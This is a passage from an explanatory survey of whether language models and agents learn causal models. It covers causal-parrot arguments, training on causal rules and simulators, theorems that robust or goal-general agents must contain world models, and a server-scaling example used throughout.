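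"Causal Parrots" makes the idea precise with a "meta SCM". A structural causal model (SCM) M₂ is meta with respect to another, M₁, if observations of M₂ are enough to answer interventional questions about M₁.

Their example is the finding that countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified M₁, we flip three fair coins for each country. The country is rich if the first lands heads. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and the second lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and the third lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate.

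M₂ has a single variable, W, whose value is the graph of M₁. The graph has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates, but none between chocolate and laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that making a country eat more chocolate wouldn't affect how many laureates it has, so the answer to the interventional question is a quarter, not a half.

For the server, W could be the sentence "The scaling rule adds workers when traffic is high, and workers don't attract traffic" in the operators' manual. That sentence and the full log are enough to calculate the 35%. A model that has read the sentence has the missing assumption, even though nobody intervened on anything while it was reading.

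Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the fact was in their training text and reciting it was the best way to reduce the training error. They say a proof would have to identify the meta SCM behind the training text, show that the causal facts are the best answers under the training objective, and show that models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or at least "fiendishly difficult", so their experiments address only the last.

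The researchers first tested three models from the early 2020s (OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT) and later added GPT-4. One set of 20 questions asked about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Another 36 asked about simple physical situations, such as what we can infer about a table if a ball rolls off it.

| Model | Causal chains | Causal chains, with solved examples in the prompt | Physical situations |
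|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 45% | 100% | 61% |
| Luminous | 50% | 75% | 11% |
| OPT | 20% | 80% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | not needed | 92% |

The solved examples helped Luminous and OPT less than the table suggests. Both models tended to give the same answer to every question, and answering "yes" every time would score 75%. GPT-4's training data may have included the questions, since an earlier version of the paper was online before GPT-4 was trained.

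The researchers also asked the models for whole causal graphs. For six systems with published graphs, they asked about every pair of variables in both directions, using five wordings. The prompts gave only the variables' names, so this was a test of recall. On a five-variable graph about cancer, GPT-3 got 7 arrows wrong on average and GPT-4 got 7.4. Rewording a question could also change GPT-3's graph substantially.

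These results show that the models of the time were unreliable, but not that their correct answers were recitations. One result suggests otherwise. Without solved examples, GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains that linked invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. No document states that a Quab causes a Wahrg, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to the premises in the question. It may have learned that rule from its training text, but a student can also learn logic from a book, and we wouldn't call the student a parrot for that reason.

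If models recite, they should do better on statements that were in their training data. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested this on more than 18,000 sentences from medical abstracts, half of them from a common training corpus and half written after 2024. Seven small models had to classify each sentence as describing a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Their accuracy was almost identical on old and new sentences, and they showed no preference for original wording over paraphrases. The test therefore found no sign of recitation, but the models' accuracy was close to chance, so the results can't explain how better models succeed.

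### Does next-word training give any signal about interventions?

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Chang, 2026) offers a more formal argument and uses the term "rung collapse" for answering a question on one rung of the causal ladder with reasoning from a lower one. In one example, 70% of packages on red shelves fall because those shelves are near a busy loading dock. Someone who concludes that red shelves cause falls would predict 70% for a red shelf far from the dock, where the true figure is 10%. Answering 50% instead of 35% for the server would be the same mistake.

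Chang's main proposition is that a language model trained on an observational corpus can't reliably compute P(Y | do(X)) for causal structures "not explicitly represented" in that corpus. The proof has three steps:

- Next-word training fits conditional probabilities P(Y | X) and provides no gradient that separates them from P(Y | do(X)). (The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts the network.)
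- Correlation is symmetric, so the model can't determine which way an arrow points or find confounders.
- By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data can't settle interventional questions for arbitrary structures.

The first step confuses the distribution over words with the distribution over X and Y, the workers and the responses. Training minimises −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where each xₜ is a word. Suppose the corpus contains many short reports of two kinds. Those from the log read "the workers were on and the response was slow" (or "fast"), and those from an experiment read "we forced the workers on and the response was slow" (or "fast"). A network that predicts "slow" with probability 0.50 after both openings is right about the log reports but wrong about the experimental ones, where the correct probability is 0.35. For the experimental reports, the average gradient on the network's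 score for "slow" is the predicted probability minus the true one, 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, so training lowers that prediction until it reaches 0.35.

The signal disappears if the reports don't mention who turned the workers on. With equal numbers of each kind of report, the network would learn to predict 42.5%, which is the wrong answer to both questions.

The second step holds for the log, which is identical for the two servers with opposite arrows, but not for sentences about causes, which have a direction. "Smoking causes cancer" is far more common than "cancer causes smoking", and a next-word predictor learns the difference. The third step wrongly applies a theorem about observations of a system to a corpus, which also contains descriptions of the system's graph and of what happened when people changed the system.

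Little remains of the proposition except its qualifier, "not explicitly represented", which leaves open the loophole that Zečević and colleagues described. (Chang says they formally proved the limitation, but they present it as a conjecture.) The proposition's proof also doesn't cover structures that a user describes in the prompt. A model given the server's graph and table needs only arithmetic to reach 35%, and the theorem doesn't rule out a network learning arithmetic.

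Chang also measured how often models make the mistake, using 1,360 short scenarios in which a correlation suggests "yes" but the right answer is "no". GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly said "yes" in 17.3% of them, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. Since every correct answer was "no", a model that always doubted causal claims would get a perfect score, so the low rates are weak evidence of causal reasoning. The errors are also hard to interpret, because all six models tested got the same six scenarios wrong, and Chang flagged the official answers to three of those for review.

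Chang proposes letting the agent act. If the agent's control signal alone sets X, independently of X's usual causes, then the results follow P(Y | do(X)). Chang counts database writes, code execution and calls to other software as such actions. An agent that sets the workers according to traffic doesn't meet the condition, however well the switch works.

### Text about experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that passive data, such as text, "is not necessarily strictly observational." Data from an experiment is still experimental when someone else reads about it. Scientific articles and accounts of debugging describe what people changed, what happened next and why.

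*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), which trains a language model to choose experiments, adds that even plain causal statements carry information. A model that learns how scientists phrase these statements also learns real causal structure, because the scientists understood it when they wrote them.

Pietsch (2026) goes further in *Words as Difference Makers*, arguing that training itself resembles experimentation. Across huge amounts of varied text, a network learns which words make a difference to what follows, much as an experimenter varies one circumstance at a time. In the server example, this works when the text mentions traffic, because comparing reports that match on traffic but differ on workers adjusts for traffic. It can't correct for a confounder that the text never mentions.

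Reported actions can also mislead a learner, just as the doctors' actions misled the agent that couldn't see the patients' ages. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem in learners that imitate an expert.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

An agent might also learn from text how to find causes, rather than the causes themselves. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned only by imitating records of an expert. Each record covered a new system of five variables, A to E, with its own graph and effect sizes. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention.

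In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. The researchers let the trained agent act in systems where D was the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its five experiments, discovered the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules. Two of those rules used only correlations, and the other two repeated or reversed whichever action had seemed most effective. In another test with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations it had never seen.

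This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. The agent learned a procedure, and using it produced interventional data. It couldn't have learned from the records that D affects E. In follow-up tests, merely watching the new system was not enough.

Explanations also helped. In another task, the agent had to pick an object that was unique in some respect. In the training records, the right object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agent couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

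The researchers gave a text version of a related task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four examples of someone experimenting to find which of three properties earned a reward. The answer was always one of two properties in the examples and the third in the test. Chinchilla could still experiment and choose correctly, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

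The systems had only five variables and no feedback loops, and the expert's demonstrations were nearly perfect. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to work better, and cite earlier studies in which agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) learned to intervene on an environment and use its causal structure. The argument from passive data doesn't apply to those agents, because they collect interventional data while they train. It also applies less directly to deployed language models, many of which go through some interactive training after they are trained on text.

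### Training on causal rules

If ordinary text teaches causal reasoning only patchily, researchers can write text that teaches it systematically. In *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024) generated about 175,000 examples of a single rule, transitivity. In a typical example, the premise is that X1 causes X2 and X2 causes X3, the question is whether X1 causes X3, and the answer is "yes". They trained a 67-million-parameter network from scratch on these examples alone, so it could not have learned from other text.

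The training graphs were chains of three to six variables, some with arrows reversed at random. The tests used longer chains, shuffled sentences and graphs with branches. On shuffled chains of nine variables with some reversed arrows, the network was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4 and 61% for a network trained only on forward chains. On branched graphs with twelve variables, it was right 71% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

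A harder rule, d-separation, determines from a graph which variables become independent when we hold others fixed. For example, if traffic affects a queue only through the workers, then traffic and the queue are independent at any given worker setting. On branched graphs, a network trained from scratch on this rule scored 70% with five variables and 52% with twelve. After the same training, a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 80% with five variables and 67% with twelve. GPT-4 stayed close to 50%.

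Some of this transferred to tests that other researchers had written. Llama's accuracy on d-separation questions rose from 60% to 70% when the answers were yes or no, and from 33% to 50% when they were multiple-choice. Another test asks which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. It is scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false positives. Training on transitivity raised Llama's F1 from 0.18 to 0.37, above GPT-4's 0.29, but only 28% of the claims the trained model accepted were correct.

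Transitivity is a limited test of causal knowledge because other relations, such as "is taller than", are also transitive. A network could learn to follow chains of sentences without learning anything specific to causes. Transitivity also fails for causes when a total effect cancels to zero, a case that Vashishtha and colleagues rule out by assumption.

### Training on causal simulators

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) trains models on complete SCMs instead of single rules. A language model writes each SCM as a short Python program, adding one variable at a time up to ten, and automatic checks reject programs that fail to run or whose graphs contain loops. Running a program gives correct answers to interventional questions. It also gives correct answers to counterfactual questions, using the same three steps that gave 2/3 in the server example, although the mechanisms here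 are mostly deterministic.

The variables have meaningless four-letter names, so a model can't answer from memory. The researchers had Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, attempt questions, and then trained it on its own correct solutions. It started with two-variable systems and moved up to eight variables. To get credit, it had to predict every variable in the system.

| Test | Before training | After training | GPT-5.5 |
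|---|---|---|---|
| New programs with meaningless names | 14.7% | 39.2% | 44.7% |
| Programs about medicine | 18.3% | 31.1% | 60.9% |

The gains shrank as the tests moved further from the training material. On arithmetic word problems converted into programs, counterfactual accuracy rose from 23% to 36%, but interventional accuracy only from 14% to 16%. On three published probability networks, overall scores rose from 1–6.5% to 5.5–15.5%. On ten-variable medical systems described in ordinary language, accuracy rose from 2% to 15.5%, and to 20.5% with extra training on descriptions of meaningless systems.

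One comparison casts some doubt on whether the model improved mainly by learning how interventions work. Astorga and colleagues trained other copies on simulators in which every mechanism was a logical OR, or every mechanism was an XOR (true when an odd number of inputs are true). Interventions work the same way in these simulators as in any others, so the copies should have improved too. Yet their average counterfactual accuracy on the outside tests was 11% and 12%, compared with 18% for the model trained on the varied programs and 11% with no training. Much of that model's gain may have come from practice at tracing varied code. Astorga and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee that a model has learned mechanisms that hold everywhere.

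In both projects, the question includes the causal graph or the full program. The results show that training can improve how a language model uses a causal model it is given, but they leave open whether the language model could work out the right causal model for an unfamiliar system.

### A limit on data

The argument still establishes a limit on what some data can identify. If all the available evidence about a system comes from records made without intervention, and nothing is known about its causal graph, then many of its effects remain undetermined for any learner, including a human statistician. None of the arguments above establishes a further limit specific to language models. Their frequent mistakes may be due to poor training or limited capacity, but we can't determine that from a theorem about identification.

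The limit still matters in practice because writers describe some systems in detail and others hardly at all, and they make causal mistakes that a model can learn. In Chang's tests, 33 of the 42 scenarios that at least four of the six models failed were about history. Chang suggests this is partly because historians often present one cause as the whole explanation, and nobody can rerun the events to check.

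Text can give an agent a reasonable guess about the causes in a new system, but the guess may be wrong. Suppose an agent receives the server's full log and doesn't know whether traffic drives the workers or the workers attract traffic. If it has read that traffic drives the workers on nine in ten such servers, it should expect 36.5% of responses to be slow with the workers kept on and 58.2% with them off. Keeping them on is the better choice as long as the probability that traffic drives the workers is above about 24%. But this choice would be wrong on one server in ten, and reading more about servers in general wouldn't reveal which one. The agent could find out by setting the workers by coin toss for a while, because traffic would then depend on the coin only if the workers attract traffic.

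## Must a capable agent have learned a causal model?

We can also start from what an agent can do and ask what it must have learned. Suppose an agent keeps making good decisions no matter how someone changes the server. Several theorems published since 2024 show that, under strong conditions, such an agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of the server. Richens and Everitt proved the first in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024).

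### The decision problem

In their setting, an environment consists of variables that affect one another according to a causal graph. The agent makes a single decision, perhaps after observing some of the variables, and receives a utility, which is a score that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The causal model is this graph plus the probability of each variable given its parents. It has no noise terms, so it covers interventions but not counterfactuals.

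On the server, the agent's decision can be to bet "slow" or "fast" before each request, without seeing the traffic. It gets one point if it is right. A tester then changes the server using local interventions, each of which replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. For a variable with two values, the tester can set it to either value, flip it, or leave it alone. Making traffic depend on the workers is not a local intervention. It would create a loop on a server whose workers already depend on traffic, so a tester would need to know the graph before using it.

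The tester can also mix interventions, applying each σᵢ with probability pᵢ:

P(v | σ*) = Σ pᵢ · P(v | σᵢ)

For example, the tester might keep the workers on and also force one response in five to be slow. The tester tells the agent exactly which mixture applies, and the agent must bet without practice. Announcing the change makes the task easier, so an agent that wasn't told would need at least the same knowledge. The agent's regret is its shortfall in expected score.

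The theorems rely on three assumptions. The decision must not affect the variables that determine the score, which is true of a bet but not of turning on workers. The best policy must depend on the environment, which it would not if betting "slow" always earned a point. The set of variables must include all common causes, although the agent does not have to observe them.

Richens and Everitt prove three results:

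- Theorem 1: the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the score.
- Theorem 2: if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture, its policies determine an approximate model. The error in each probability is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.
- Theorem 3: conversely, anyone with a causal model whose errors are at most ε can find policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε, for any score that depends on the same variables.

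The first two hold for "almost all" environments, in the same probability-one sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. One kind of exception is an environment where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average. Such a variable might never change the best decision, so the agent's decisions would carry no information about it.

### Reading the model from bets

Suppose the tester keeps the workers on. Responses are slow 35% of the time, so the agent should bet "fast". The tester now also forces responses to be slow with probability q. The chance of a slow response becomes

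q + (1 − q) × 0.35

which reaches one half at q = 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.231. An agent that knows the effect of the workers switches its bet there. The tester doesn't need to know the 35% in advance, because the switch point reveals it: (0.5 − 0.231) / (1 − 0.231) = 0.35. An agent that relies on the log's correlation expects 50% slow responses, so it is already indifferent at q = 0.

With the workers off, responses are slow 60% of the time, so the agent should bet "slow". If the tester forces responses to be fast with probability q, the chance of a slow response is (1 − q) × 0.60, which falls to one half at q = 1/6. Above that value the agent should bet "fast", so the tester can calculate the 0.60 from the value of q at which the agent switches its bet.

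The general proof uses the same trick. The tester mixes an intervention σ with another, σ′, which sets every variable to a value that makes a different decision best. If Δ is the expected advantage of the first decision over the second, then at the switch point

(1 − q) · Δ(σ) + q · Δ(σ′) = 0

The outcome under σ′ is certain, so the tester knows Δ(σ′) and can solve for Δ(σ). For the server with workers on, Δ(σ) is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and Δ(σ′) is −1, which again gives q = 0.231.

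Repeating this for other interventions reveals the rest of the server.

| What the tester sets | Chance of a slow response | Switch point |
|---|---|---|
| workers on | 0.35 | 0.231, forcing slow |
| workers off | 0.60 | 0.167, forcing fast |
| traffic high | 0.66 | 0.242, forcing fast |
| traffic low | 0.26 | 0.324, forcing slow |
| traffic high, workers off | 0.90 | 0.444, forcing fast |
| traffic high, workers on | 0.60 | 0.167, forcing fast |
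| traffic low, workers off | 0.30 | 0.286, forcing slow |
| traffic low, workers on | 0.10 | 0.444, forcing slow |

The last four rows give the mechanism for responses, which depends on both traffic and workers. The tester can use this mechanism to infer whether traffic affects the workers. With traffic forced high, the rate is 0.66, a weighted average of 0.60 with workers on and 0.90 with workers off, so the workers must be on 80% of the time. With traffic forced low, the same calculation gives 20%, so traffic does affect the workers.

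The first two rows show whether the workers also affect traffic. With workers on, 0.35 is a weighted average of 0.60 and 0.10, so traffic must be high half the time. It is also high half the time with workers off, so the workers have no effect on it. On the second server, where workers attract traffic, the rates would be 0.50 with workers on and 0.42 with them off, and the same calculation would give high traffic 80% and 20% of the time, respectively. A good agent's bets therefore distinguish the two servers even though their logs are identical.

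The tester has now recovered all seven of the server's probabilities and all three arrows from bets about responses alone. The agent never had to predict traffic or workers. Richens and Everitt point out that the agent's decisions depend only on how the score responds to interventions, yet they determine every causal relationship upstream of the score, including those between hidden variables. This is a reply to the objection that the theorem assumes much of what it proves, on the grounds that an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must already have some interventional knowledge.

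### Agents that make mistakes

An agent with some regret may switch its bet too early or too late. With the workers on and regret of up to 5 percentage points, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.192 and q = 0.269. The tester's estimate would then fall between 0.316 and 0.381 instead of being exactly 0.35. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles the error. As the error grows, the tester misses weak arrows first, because it can't distinguish a small effect from an error of the same size.

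By contrast, an agent that follows the log's correlations has regret of up to 31 points in these tests. With the workers off, it expects 42% of responses to be slow, so it keeps betting "fast" until the tester forces about 14% of responses to be slow. By then, 66% of responses are actually slow. A tight enough limit on regret therefore rules out an agent that relies on correlations.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden variables. They recovered the graphs and probabilities from simulated agents and measured how the errors depended on regret. The simulation did not involve language models.

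The theorem also implies that, without further assumptions, no training method can turn the server's log alone into an agent with low regret under every intervention. If one could, the log would determine the causal graph, but two servers with opposite arrows produce the same log. The method would need more information, such as a sentence from the operators' manual or data collected after a change. Seeing how often the workers come on after someone has forced traffic up could be enough to reveal which way the arrow points.

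### Goals that take many steps

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues conclude that an agent must have an internal model if it can achieve a wide range of goals in a fixed environment.

The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability Pₛₛ′(a), and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximation of these probabilities. Each goal the agent receives is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach s, then reach s′ next", or an either-or combination of such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n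 if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

To put the server in this form, suppose that traffic varies independently from one request to the next, the agent sets the workers before each request, and the state records whether the last response was slow. Turning the workers on then leads to a slow response with probability 0.35. The tester offers a choice between two goals, which the agent makes with its first action:

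- Start with the workers on, then get at most k slow responses in 100 trials with workers on.
- Start with the workers off, then get more than k slow responses in 100 such trials.

The best agent picks the second goal when k is small and switches to the first at k = 35, the median number of slow responses. The extraction algorithm subtracts one half from 35 and divides by 100, which gives an estimate of 0.345. No one has to run the 100 trials, because the agent's first action reveals its choice.

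For agents that sometimes fail, the error in each estimated probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with m trials has depth 2m + 1, because each trial takes two steps. For P = 0.35, the bound is:

| Failure rate δ | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.477 | 0.151 | 0.048 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still contain a fairly accurate model if it can do so on sufficiently long goals. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a response fails once in 1,000 requests, then with 100 trials and δ = 0.1 the bound permits an error of 0.0033, over three times the true probability. Such an agent might have learned nothing about these failures, which often matter most to a server's operators.

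Agents with only immediate goals need no world model. The best action is to turn the workers on if the goal is a fast response to the next request, and off if the goal is a slow one. This rule is optimal whether the two rates of slow responses are 35% and 60% or 1% and 99%. Richens and colleagues prove in general that such an agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. The bets in the 2024 theorem are also single decisions, but the tester varies their odds, which provides the fine-grained comparisons that long goals provide here.

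The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as training increased. With 10,000 steps of training, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and longer goals did not reduce it further.

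Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still worked well on average, but the agents were built to learn a transition model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a known world model from behaviour. It gives no evidence that an agent built without such a model would develop one.

### New environments and new goals

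An agent needs less causal knowledge under the 2025 theorem than under the 2024 one. Suppose an agent can only restart the server or wait, while something else sets the number of workers. To pursue any sequence of goals, it needs to know how often each combination of traffic, workers and responses follows each of its two actions. If these frequencies are the same on a server where traffic drives the number of workers and on one where the workers attract traffic, the same plans are best on both, and the agent never needs to know which kind of server it has.

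If somebody then forces the workers on, the agent does need to know, because responses will be slow 35% of the time on one server and 50% of the time on the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They suggest that abilities might form a ladder like Pearl's, with each rung requiring more causal knowledge than the one below it.

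A transition model is still causal in one respect, since it predicts the effects of the agent's own actions. Kori and Russo (2026) note in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that this literature mostly treats world models as transition models. They add that a prediction conditioned on an action gives that action's effect only if the actions were random or no unrecorded variable influenced both action and outcome. A model fitted to the scaling rule's log without the traffic column fails this condition.

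### Actions, hidden states and memory

The 2024 theorem assumes that an agent does not affect its environment, but an agent that runs a server does affect it. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes the traffic and other drivers' behaviour by taking up space in a lane. Ceriscioli and Mohan later proved, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), that agents must learn a causal model even when they affect their environment. Their theorem would cover an agent that controls the workers itself, although the procedure for extracting the model requires the agent to supply an optimal policy for each change.

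Two papers from 2026 extend the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) does this for failure rates below one half. On an either-or goal, an agent that chooses by coin toss and then carries out its choice well succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, so it can achieve a failure rate of one half without knowing which option is more likely. For P = 0.35, 100 trials and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's error bound is 0.076, compared with 0.050 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

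Cifuentes also shows that the agent need not be so general. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, but a proof that uses only either-or goals needs far fewer, and the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to log n / n.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops the requirement that the agent do well on every goal and assumes only low regret on average. Suppose that an agent bets between two outcomes, and the likelier one has probability ½ + m. If it picks the wrong side with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

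δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

With the workers on, "fast" has probability 0.65, so m is 0.15 and δ is 0.46w. An agent with 5% regret on this bet therefore chooses wrongly at most 11% of the time. Close bets are less informative because mistakes on them add little regret.

Nayebi calls these results selection theorems because they show what internal structure we select for when we require an agent to succeed on a given set of tasks. They also cover environments that the agent can only partly observe. In these environments, different hidden mechanisms can lead to identical behaviour on every goal up to a given depth, so a tester can't always recover the true transition probabilities. But Nayebi proves that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

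Nayebi also proves that perfect knowledge of the effects of actions doesn't determine the answers to counterfactual questions. The slow request from the first section is an example, since an agent could win every bet in the table above with either of the two noise models in that example, or with neither. Deterministic environments are again an exception.

In all the theorems so far about changed environments, the tester tells the agent what has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that must find this out for itself. Suppose the agent may be on either of the two servers with identical logs. Keeping the workers on is better by 25 percentage points on the first server, and keeping them off is better by 8 points on the second. To do well on both, the agent must remember something that differs between them, such as the result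 of an experiment.

They also prove a minimum difference between the agent's memories on the two servers. If the agent falls short of the best result by at most 1 point on average on each server, and the wrong choice loses at least 8 points, then it chooses wrongly at most one time in eight on either. The distributions of its memory on the two servers must therefore differ by at least 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If both servers were equally likely, someone who could read the memory could guess the server correctly at least 87.5% of the time.

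A note that reads "second server" would meet this condition, but it contains no causal model on its own. Yamin and colleagues need a stronger premise to recover the effects of actions from memory. The memory must contain enough information to estimate how well each action would do on a rich set of one-step goals. For a language-model agent, the relevant memory would include its context and notes, so the knowledge needn't be in the network's weights.

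### Earlier theorems about regulators and preferences

The idea that success requires a model is much older than these results. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is much weaker than the title. It shows that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state of the system in the same way, and they counted this fixed rule as a model. A rule that gives the same response in every state qualifies, so an agent that keeps the workers on regardless of traffic would be a "model" of the server.

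*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's result covers only regulators that are no more complex than necessary. It uses a different definition of a model to prove a version that applies to every good regulator, but this version allows the model to be trivial. The newer theorems avoid this problem by requiring success under many changes or on many goals, which no constant response could achieve.

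Representation theorems start from an agent's preferences instead of its success. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximising expected utility, given some probabilities for states of the world and utilities for outcomes. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) extends this to preferences over interventions. If an agent's preferences satisfy the paper's axioms, the agent acts as if it had a causal model, a probability distribution over background conditions and a utility function. The paper also establishes when the causal model is unique. *Causality* (Schenone, 2018) gives axioms that hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents the agent's preferences.

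These theorems show what an agent treats as true. The imagined agent that believes workers attract traffic has consistent preferences, including a preference for having the workers off, and a representation theorem would assign it a graph with the arrow reversed. Richens and Everitt's theorem would not apply to this agent because its regret is too high. Their theorem requires competence, which, unlike consistency, is evidence about the real environment.

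The two approaches can be combined. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent succeeds by the standards of its own world model, rather than in reality, their algorithm recovers that model. This requires much less than Savage's axioms, since the agent only has to choose an action for each goal, not rank all the alternatives. A tester could use the algorithm to find out what a mistaken agent believes.

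### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems shows that an agent represents a causal model internally or uses one to decide. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, makes this point about the 2024 result, and Richens and colleagues make it about their own. They prove that the policy determines the model, so someone who could query the policy could work out the model.

The server example shows how little this may imply about the agent. Each of the server's three variables has two values and four local interventions, including leaving it alone, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations. An agent with a table of the probability of a slow response in each situation could average the right rows for any mixture and win every bet. The tester would then extract the true graph and all seven probabilities. But the agent would have no mechanism for traffic or workers that anyone could alter,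 so it would not hold a causal model of the three variables by the working definition given earlier. Such a table would need an impractical amount of storage for a larger system, but the proof sets no limit on storage.

The extraction also depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose an agent values a correct "slow" twice as much as a correct "fast". With the workers on, it would bet "slow" immediately, because 2 × 0.35 is more than 0.65. A tester who assumed equal values would conclude that it expected slow responses at least half the time. Levine notes that behaviour can't reveal both an agent's goal and its world model without further assumptions, because many combinations of goal and model explain the same behaviour.

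Success in ordinary use isn't enough either. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs an agent with three actions and a world model that predicts the same worthless result for all of them. The prediction is correct for the one action the agent always takes, so the model fits perfectly over any number of episodes. The agent also never considers the third action, so an observer can't tell how much of its lost reward came from the model and how much from its limited search. Likewise, years of good performance with the workers on wouldn't show what an agent expects when they are off.

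Noisy answers are a further problem in practice. If an agent always answers the same question the same way, a tester can find a switch point to within 0.001 in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. But a language-model agent may bet differently when asked the same question twice, and one wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. The extraction algorithm for the 2024 theorem assumes unlimited exact queries. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many queries are enough when each returns one sampled action, and how that number depends on the agent's regret. He suggests starting with two-variable environments.

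The hardest premise to meet is the agent's competence. A real server's response times depend on disks, databases, other customers and the queries people send. The 2024 theorem requires the agent to have low regret under every local intervention on each of these variables, and the proofs don't show that any current language-model agent comes close. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned less complete models, which fits the working definition's requirement to state a model's scope.

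For such agents, the contrapositive may be more useful. If an agent doesn't know whether traffic drives the workers, it must make poor decisions under some intervention, and a tester can look for that intervention. But when an agent fails, the theorem doesn't show whether it lacked a good model or had one and planned badly.

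## How is an agent given an explicit causal model, and does it help?

If an agent lacks a good causal model, its designers can supply one or have the agent build one as it works. Most designs follow the same cycle, in which the language model usually does the steps that need background knowledge and ordinary software does those that need exact calculation.

| Step | Language model | Other software | What can go wrong |
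|---|---|---|---|
| Choose variables | lists what might matter, from the task and the manual | checks what the data contain | an important cause is missing |
| Propose a graph | suggests arrows | tests them against data and rejects loops | several graphs fit equally well |
| Build mechanisms | writes them as code | estimates probabilities | the data are confounded |
| Simulate actions | chooses which actions to try | runs the model for each one | small errors grow over many steps |
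| Act | picks an action | blocks actions that break a rule | the language model ignores the simulation |
| Compare | interprets any mismatch | measures the gap between prediction and outcome | the action never tests the faulty part |
| Revise | proposes a new explanation | refits the numbers | a number changes but the graph stays wrong |

### A correct calculation with a missing variable

Suppose the server's log has no traffic column, and the language model lists only two variables, workers and responses. It correctly proposes an arrow from workers to responses. The software accepts the arrow because the two are correlated. It then estimates from the log that responses are slow 50% of the time with workers on and 42% with them off.

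In a graph with this single arrow, the truncated factorisation reduces to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). The engine therefore predicts these same rates when someone switches the workers on or off, and it recommends switching them off. It has applied the formula correctly, but switching the workers off actually leaves 60% of responses slow.

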